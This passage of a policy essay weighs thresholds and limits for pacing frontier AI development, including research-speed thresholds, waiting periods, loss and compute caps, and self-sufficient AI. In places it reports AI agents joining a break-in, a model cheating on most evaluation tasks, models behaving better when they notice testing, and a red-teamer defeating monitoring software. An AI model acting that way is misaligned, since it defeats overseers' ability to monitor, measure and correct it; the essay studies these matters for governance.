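The August report again found that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic had updated the threshold's wording, which its *Risk Report* (2026) discusses, and now had evidence from CoBench, a test that helps judge whether its models could replace its researchers.

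Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that CoBench asks a model to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that scores 85% could replace its research staff. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2.

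CoBench is a clear improvement on asking 16 people for their opinion, because its problems are real and have known answers. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the scores understate how often the models would succeed on the full range. But working out why something went wrong is only part of research, so a model could reach the 85% line and still be poor at deciding what to study next. The company also chose that line itself.

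The August report also describes the doubling as a possible early warning rather than a sign that the danger has arrived. Anthropic worries most that automated research will bring an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, that is about three to ten years of progress in one. The bottom of that range is not far above the threshold, so if the pace is rising quickly, there is little time between the warning and the danger.

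In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic changed its verdict a few days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the prospectus the company had filed for investors. In an earlier version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold,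 though it was uncertain.

Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording supports this reading. But someone who read only the model's documentation would have misunderstood where the company stood. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion of this part of the documentation "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

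It is also unclear how much the new verdict requires. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross the threshold, that rule may not apply yet.

### Moving the line as models approach it

A company that has written its own threshold has a reason to change it when crossing it would be expensive. Anthropic's record gives some grounds for concern. In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two, with one level for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. By July 2026 the first level required replacing the entire research staff, which is far harder. Mowshowitz reports that by August a substantial number of the company's engineers said it might be possible to replace junior employees completely within several months, so the company might have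 been very close to crossing the original threshold.

The baseline for acceleration also changed. In February 2026 the policy's threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the baseline was the fastest sustained pace achieved without much help from AI. If Anthropic's progress followed the industry trend that Epoch AI found, doubling the 2018–2024 average meant reaching about 2.2 times the pace before April 2024, while doubling the fastest pace means reaching about 3.8 times that pace. The new baseline is better at excluding speed-ups caused by people, but it makes the threshold much harder to cross.

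A third change removed an ambiguity. Anthropic explained in April that readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the rate of progress. That was the more natural reading, but the choice mattered because the median respondent in the company's March survey already claimed a fourfold increase in output, which would have put Anthropic past the threshold if it had meant productivity.

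Developers can also weaken the responses their thresholds require. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not be certain the model would be safe. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This may be a good reason, but such competition was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge.

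The best defence of these changes is that early thresholds had to be provisional. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy, it said that two years of use had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits. Companies would also have good reason to write only weak rules if they could never loosen them.

In at least one case, Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by doing more than the threshold required. Under its old policy, crossing the entry-level threshold would have required it to explain the main risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to confidently rule out a crossing, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the risk of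 sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Mowshowitz expects companies to ignore a crossing that seems harmless, and to take precautions against an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of the threshold. He still wants them to honour thresholds when doing so seems pointless, because the value of committing in advance is that a company cannot argue its way out later. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but thinks companies should need much more of it, especially when a crossing is close.

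As a modest remedy, companies that reword a threshold could keep reporting for a year or so whether their models cross the old version. Anthropic already publishes a record of its changes. If it also had to report when its models had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, readers could judge whether the revision improved the threshold or let the company avoid it.

### What outside evaluators can add

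Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot overturn the decision.

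The review is compulsory only once Anthropic itself has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold. An outside check would be at least as valuable when the company wrongly believes that no model has crossed it. Anthropic invited METR's 2026 reviews without waiting for such a conclusion, and since April the trust has been able to request a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

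Evaluators who work inside a company can check things that a reader of its reports has to take on trust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because Anthropic's monitors cover much of its models' reasoning, and monitors that covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. An outsider with only a written description of the software could hardly have learned how easily the researcher would defeat it, or that current models would struggle to do the same.

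The same kind of access would have helped with the February survey. An embedded evaluator could have read the five conversations instead of summaries, or asked the employees directly.

Companies are easier to compare when they take part in the same exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside them. The pilot did not cover research speed, but a similar assessment could apply one definition of acceleration to all four companies.

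Access usually comes with conditions. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it didn't do so and made no redactions. METR said it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions in future. For the November review, METR describes only a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the redacted material mattered to METR's conclusions. Under the policy, reviewers also cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income.

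The speed of review is a harder problem. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR's November review appeared 113 days after the date the August report covers. Models' time horizons double in about that time, at the latest rate METR has measured. An evaluator who stayed inside the company between reports could give an opinion before a model went into wide internal use, while the company could still act on it.

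## Rules that do not depend on measuring acceleration

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and still would not have been surprised if the company were moving at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace. Several people have proposed rules that depend instead on facts a company can look up in its own records. All four rules in the table aim to stop AI from improving faster than people can check it.

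| Rule | What an inspector looks at | What the company may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When training ended and how staff have used the model since | Use a new model to make future models more capable until the wait is over |
| Limit on pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | Train a model that predicts better than the limit allows |
| Limit on research compute | What each of the company's chips was doing | Spend more than a set share of compute on making AI more capable |
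| Cap on training compute | The number of operations used to train a model | Train a model with more operations than the cap allows |

### A waiting period for new models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data and to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, AI would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, Amodei would bar anyone from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen that delay substantially.

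Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then give humanity 84 more days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

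Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice, staff would continue working with the previous model. Suppose research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, staff would do what would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so each wait would delay them by only 4.7 days, or 28 days over six generations.

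Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar answer with a more detailed calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of the path to superintelligence. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

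Besides adding delay, a waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. A model with unintended aims could do the most lasting damage while doing that work. Fourteen days is still too short for this examination. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days to comment, so an outside review on that schedule would arrive after the company had started using the model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the review and some repairs.

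A waiting period also has more effect when the new model is a large improvement. A 60-day wait delays research by 48 days if the new model would make research five times as fast as the old one does, but by only 20 days if it would make research 1.5 times as fast. The waiting period also sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement, which, by Ord's argument, rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

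The rule's weak points are its definitions. A company could release a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and never have to wait. It could declare training finished early, wait out the required period, and then resume training, or let staff use an unfinished version. It could also assign the new model to safety research or product development, where much of what it produced would help capabilities research anyway. An inspector with access to the company's records could catch the most obvious evasions, but would often have to judge what a piece of work was for.

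The AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's proposals but thought they did not go nearly far enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. The forecasters also estimated that Anthropic's separate decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

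### Limits on pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if p was 50% and 0.11 if p was 90%. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen, and a lower average means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss.

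OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this number to control the pace of AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the techniques behind modern AI exploit the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

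Loss has advantages over a set of benchmarks. It reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, and it stays informative after models have solved every problem in a benchmark. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model may learn dangerous habits.

Test loss may also give some warning of future capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's main test data to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so anyone setting a limit at 0.70 would be guessing which abilities would appear below it.

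Such a limit could apply very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Falling from there to 0.70 would take 17 months at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

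This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that METR put the speed-up in loss at about 4 to 10 times, and that capability scores had not accelerated as much. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

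Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The clearest is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table shows four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

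| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical loss but score 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

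Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how it winds down training, add a second training objective, or leave the test data in a format the model isn't used to. 机器之心 explains that these changes need not weaken the finished model, and that customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie.

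Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could evade a perplexity limit. It could train an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite because −log(0) is infinite. Any auditor would spot that, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from legitimate choices. For instance, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training code and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

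Comparing companies is easier. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so OpenAI's 0.76 can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.24. But Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Unreleased models would have to be tested too, because in August Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost as low as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later.

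Kaplan's most serious objection is that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies cannot improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. His evidence comes from four recent Claude models that went through similar later training. An automated audit gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 (lower is better), and the scores fell steadily to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

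A company that is limited in one area will look for progress in areas that are not limited. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still think OpenAI's proposal would do more good than harm as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they would like to add other limits.

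They worry more about an "overhang" of progress that companies have made but are not yet using. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, several improvements could arrive at once. Somebody could also steal the methods in the meantime.

### Limits on research compute

A company makes discoveries much more slowly if it has few chips to test ideas on. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In one of their examples, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, and serving customers becomes the largest use, at 51%.

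The company would first log every job its chips run, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and which code, data or AI agents it involved. It would then convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how much compute was idle. It would publish the totals every two weeks or so, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish through a channel where false statements are punished, such as its financial disclosures.

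The scope of such a rule depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any compute that makes AI even slightly more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI assistants that help with any of these. It also covers compute used for customers' conversations if the company later trains on them. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would count because it makes the model more useful as well as safer.

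They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition, but argue that they don't need one as long as work outside the limit cannot advance capabilities much. A broad definition is the right choice, because if mixed work were exempt, a company would have a strong reason to describe everything as mixed. The drawback is that some of the most useful safety research would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 20%.

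A company could cheat by renting chips that do not appear in its records, or by labelling capabilities work as something else. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, published reports would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be picked. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a limit of 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed but still far below 66%.

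The size of the resulting slowdown in AI progress is less certain. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the research compute. In the simple formula Kwa used, compute has an exponent of 0.45, so software progress would fall to 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed if researchers kept as much AI help as before. The slowdown would be larger than this because the limit also covers the compute that runs their AI assistants.

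The effect would also wear off as companies added compute, because the rule limits the share used for research and not the amount. A company that expanded its data centres 3.3-fold would have as much research compute at 20% as it used to have at 66%. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but companies would have less reason to accept it. Under either version, a company that broke the rule could move its chips back to research very quickly, so this rule also has an overhang.

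Its main strength is that it slows most kinds of AI research at once, including reinforcement learning and the search for better pretraining methods. The same records could also help enforce a waiting period, since they would show which model took part in which job.

### Caps on training compute

Compute is the oldest basis for rules on frontier AI because people can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is six operations per model weight per token of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations.

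Legislators have mostly used such figures to decide which developers have extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations to define frontier models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, suggests 10^25 and would apply the rules only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

A cap goes further and forbids the training. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead the agreement.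 To make hidden training difficult, it would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier below that figure even with no limit on how fast it did research. If so, a cap at 10^26 would barely restrain the companies it was meant for, and laws that use 10^26 as a trigger could miss some of the most capable models.

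Some caps could still be useful. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with 10^26. A cap at 10^24 would still be a hundred times lower than the second figure.

backslashN's own worry is about secret projects, which become easier to hide as training needs fewer chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, over 1,500 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, 16 chips would be enough after about seven years. If software progress were three times as fast, the requirement would fall to a twenty-seventh each year, and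 16 chips would be enough after a little over two. Trends may not continue that far, but the calculation shows why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

Companies can also get around a cap without better algorithms. They can use a large existing model to write training data for a new one, or keep adding training to an old model and count each addition separately. They can also run a finished model for longer on each problem, which uses compute only after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that this last method was making rules based on the scale of pretraining less effective.

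Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. This supports limiting a company's total research compute more than it supports capping any single training run.

### When the rules apply and how strict they are

None of these rules includes a reason to start on a particular date. That isn't a problem for Larsen and colleagues, who think AI companies should slow down now. Anyone who agrees can support the rules without an acceleration threshold. Amodei does not agree, at least about stopping, and neither do most of the legislators who would have to pass the laws.

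Rules that cause little disruption can start without a threshold. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait without first establishing how fast its research was going, and other companies could do the same. Cutting research compute from 66% to 20% would be very expensive, and few companies or governments will accept that without evidence that something has changed. Faster research is the most relevant evidence, since all four rules exist to slow research down, but other evidence could also persuade them.

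Acceleration also affects how strict most of the rules need to be. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, and AI then doubles the speed of software progress. To keep the same models out of reach, a cap on training compute would have to fall to a ninth of its level each year instead of a third. A limit on research compute would also have to shrink, because AI assistants would get more research out of each chip. A waiting period might have to be longer, since each new model would be a bigger step beyond the last one people had checked. A loss limit would not need to change, because it fixes a level of ability in pretraining, though companies would reach that level sooner.

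Kaplan's alternative to a loss limit would explicitly measure how much AI is accelerating AI research, and would combine that measure with loss, a capability index, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as models' performance.

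The measurement can be much rougher when it only adjusts a rule. Suppose a law set the waiting period at 30 days times the ratio of the current pace of progress to the pace before AI contributed much. Given METR's uncertainty about Anthropic, the wait would be between 39 and 90 days, with a best guess of 60. An error would make the company wait a few weeks too long or deprive the public of a few weeks of testing. If the law instead required a halt at twice the old pace, the same uncertainty would leave it unclear whether the company had to halt.

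Research speed is the wrong basis for lifting the rules, however. A company's research might slow down because it ran short of chips, while its staff still did not know whether they could trust its models. Pachocki's proposal addresses this problem better than the others, because developers could cross a limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He has not yet said what milestone a company would have to reach or who would decide that it had done so.

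## Dangers that a research-speed threshold can miss

Many dangers depend on what AI can already do rather than on how fast research is moving. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and models will be able to cause a catastrophe once they score 30 points above today's best. They will reach that score in two years at the usual pace, or in one year if AI doubles that pace. An alarm that goes off when the pace doubles would give some warning in the second case but none in the first.

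The strongest case against making research acceleration the central threshold is that a catastrophe could happen without AI automating research. Only 10 of the 100 catastrophes in the 1,000 invented futures happened this way, but nobody knows the real share. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and concentrated power as separate challenges.

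### Biological weapons and loss of control

OpenAI assesses its models for several dangers separately, and the results can differ a lot. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra critical for cybersecurity and high for biology and chemistry, but below high for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI had relied on its self-improvement threshold alone, Astra would not have triggered any extra precautions.

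A model is at the high level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. OpenAI calls its verdict precautionary because two of its four tests may have become too easy to be informative, and studies in real laboratories could still change the conclusion.

A novice with a known pathogen could kill a great many people but probably could not end humanity. The critical level is closer to an existential danger because it covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional line on all four current tests for that level. The biology results therefore show that dangerous abilities can appear before a model meets a company's AI research threshold, but they don't show that an existential danger already has.

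The contrast also depends on OpenAI being right that Astra falls below the high level for AI research. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which the company considered too low for that level. But by the earlier rough conversion, the high level amounts to only about a 1.2-fold speed-up in software progress, and it would be a little surprising if Astra helped less than that.

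Loss of control is another danger that research speed doesn't measure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that same week, rates one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the high level for AI self-improvement. Two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

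Both verdicts may well have been correct, since neither was about whether agents would respect their limits. The incident is weak evidence about how a research threshold would have performed. Redwood Research estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and the system card does not assess the unreleased OpenAI model that also took part.

METR found that Sol cheated on so many tasks that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks. Without those attempts, the estimated time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The cheating was arguably the most important result, but someone interested only in research ability would treat it as a measurement problem. OpenAI had also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

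A company can lose control of its AI agents even if its research has not sped up. Automating research makes this more dangerous, because the agents may be able to tamper with their successors.

### AI that no longer needs people

AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for the end of that dependence. Cotra defines this as a population of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

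Such a population would first need robots to repair its power supply and replace worn-out equipment. It could add copies for a while by making its software more efficient. After that it would need more hardware, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building data centres and power stations. In the long run it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

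If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would soon stop working too, so an AI with long-term aims would have a strong reason to wait. But some catastrophes don't require self-sufficient AI. Cotra points out that AI could take over while still depending on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. A person who used AI to start a pandemic would not need it to be self-sufficient either. Cotra therefore warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions.

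Self-sufficiency and research speed can advance separately, because self-sufficiency depends on robots and factories as well as software. A company could make AI research ten times faster while every chip still came from a factory that would stop without its human staff. Conversely, ordinary progress in robotics could gradually automate mines, chip factories and power stations without AI research ever doubling in speed. The first case seems more likely, but a threshold based on research speed would miss the second.

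A later essay in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three stages that apply to both AI research and AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI systems. The table illustrates the stages with invented figures for a company that produces 100 units of research when people and AI work together.

| Stage | What it means | Output without people | Output without AI |
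|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can make at least some progress alone | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | Losing AI would do more damage than losing people | 50 | 40 |
| Supremacy | People only get in the way, as in chess | 105 | 10 |

None of these stages corresponds to a particular speed. AI might triple the pace of research at a company where work would still stop within weeks if the staff left. Cotra thinks AI probably hasn't reached even adequacy for research, but expects it to within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. Cotra expects the resulting AI to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need, which would help it take over production.

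If that is right, a research threshold would give early warning of self-sufficient AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer gap. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee bases this mostly on experience with robots. Small delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years before the debate, but they still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots also need better hands and must be cheap to repair. Much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running is not written down, so Lee suspects that even people might need decades to restart the industry if all its workers disappeared. Cotra replies that software probably limits robots more than their bodies do, and that companies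 will train AI on the workers' knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable. Cotra's argument about software is plausible, but Lee is right that much work remains between building a working prototype and producing millions of reliable machines.

Cotra expects weaker milestones, such as how many people AI would still need, to be more useful for policy. Cotra suggests that AI might need only a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions of people. The difference matters because a thousand people might be easy to coerce, while millions in many countries could refuse to cooperate.

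### Aguirre's defence of a general concept

Each of these milestones covers only part of the danger, which is one reason to keep a broader concept such as AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that AGI has never had a good definition and that people will not agree on when it exists. But he thinks the term points to a real danger, which comes from combining three properties that currently only humans have together: high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks well).

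Aguirre would use the combination to set legal liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and some executives could face criminal charges. Systems that lack at least one property would get lighter treatment.

| System | Property it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, without the extra liability |
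| Assistant that acts alone but has limited abilities | High intelligence | Ordinary liability |
| Brilliant adviser that cannot act on its own | Autonomy | Ordinary liability |
| AI that can run a company by itself | None | Strictest liability |

A list of separate thresholds can miss a dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose a harmful project requires four steps to succeed, and the threshold for each step is a 50% success rate. A model that succeeds at each step 45% of the time crosses no threshold, but it completes the whole project about 4% of the time. That is over 300 times as often as a model that crosses one threshold by succeeding at one step 90% of the time but succeeds at each of the others only 5% of the time, which completes the project about 0.01% of the time.

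This is a good reason to test whole projects as well as separate skills, as Karnofsky's limit evals would. It is a weaker reason to use AGI as the threshold, because a whole-project test would identify the more dangerous model without anyone having to decide whether it was AGI.

Aguirre's combination also leaves out some dangers. A narrow system for designing pathogens might lack both generality and autonomy, as might one that did little except invent better ways to train AI. To address runaway self-improvement, he separately proposes hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI and suggests banning systems that can improve themselves autonomously, so his proposal needs more than one threshold.

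A broad term may be better for politics. Aguirre's call to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence is easy to understand, whereas a progress multiplier of 2 is unlikely to move anyone to protest. Aguirre writes that large majorities of the public want slower AI development and don't want to be replaced by smarter-than-human AI. A campaign can appeal to that concern without first defining AGI.

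But people can agree about AGI without sharing any alarm about it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the term has been watered down as it has become mainstream. On one panel, the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do and asked who thought it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra, who was there partly to talk about safety, did not. Toner's argument that listeners imagine different things when they hear "AGI" applies to campaigns too. The phrase "AI that could carry on without us" is at least as vivid as "AGI" and much harder to water down.

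### Whether full research automation is close to AGI anyway

Some people may think the choice of threshold hardly matters, because AI that could do all AI research would be close to AGI. Research involves planning, writing, judging ideas and coping with surprises, so AI that did all of it would have many general abilities. It could also help build systems with the abilities it lacked.

That argument applies only to full research automation. AI could double the pace of research while people still chose every important direction, so it might cross a threshold based on acceleration years before AGI.

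Even full automation of AI research might not require much generality. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field, pointing out that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research rather than general intelligence. The result could be a system that designs excellent training methods but cannot run a vending machine at a profit, which Cotra gave as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

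The time between full research automation and AGI depends on the speed of research. Suppose it would be three years at the old pace. If research is twice as fast, the gap is 18 months, and if it is ten times as fast, the gap is less than four months. The two milestones would then be close together in time, but the choice between them would matter more. Anyone who waited for AGI would lose almost four months in which to act and would face AI that was more advanced by three years of progress at the old pace.

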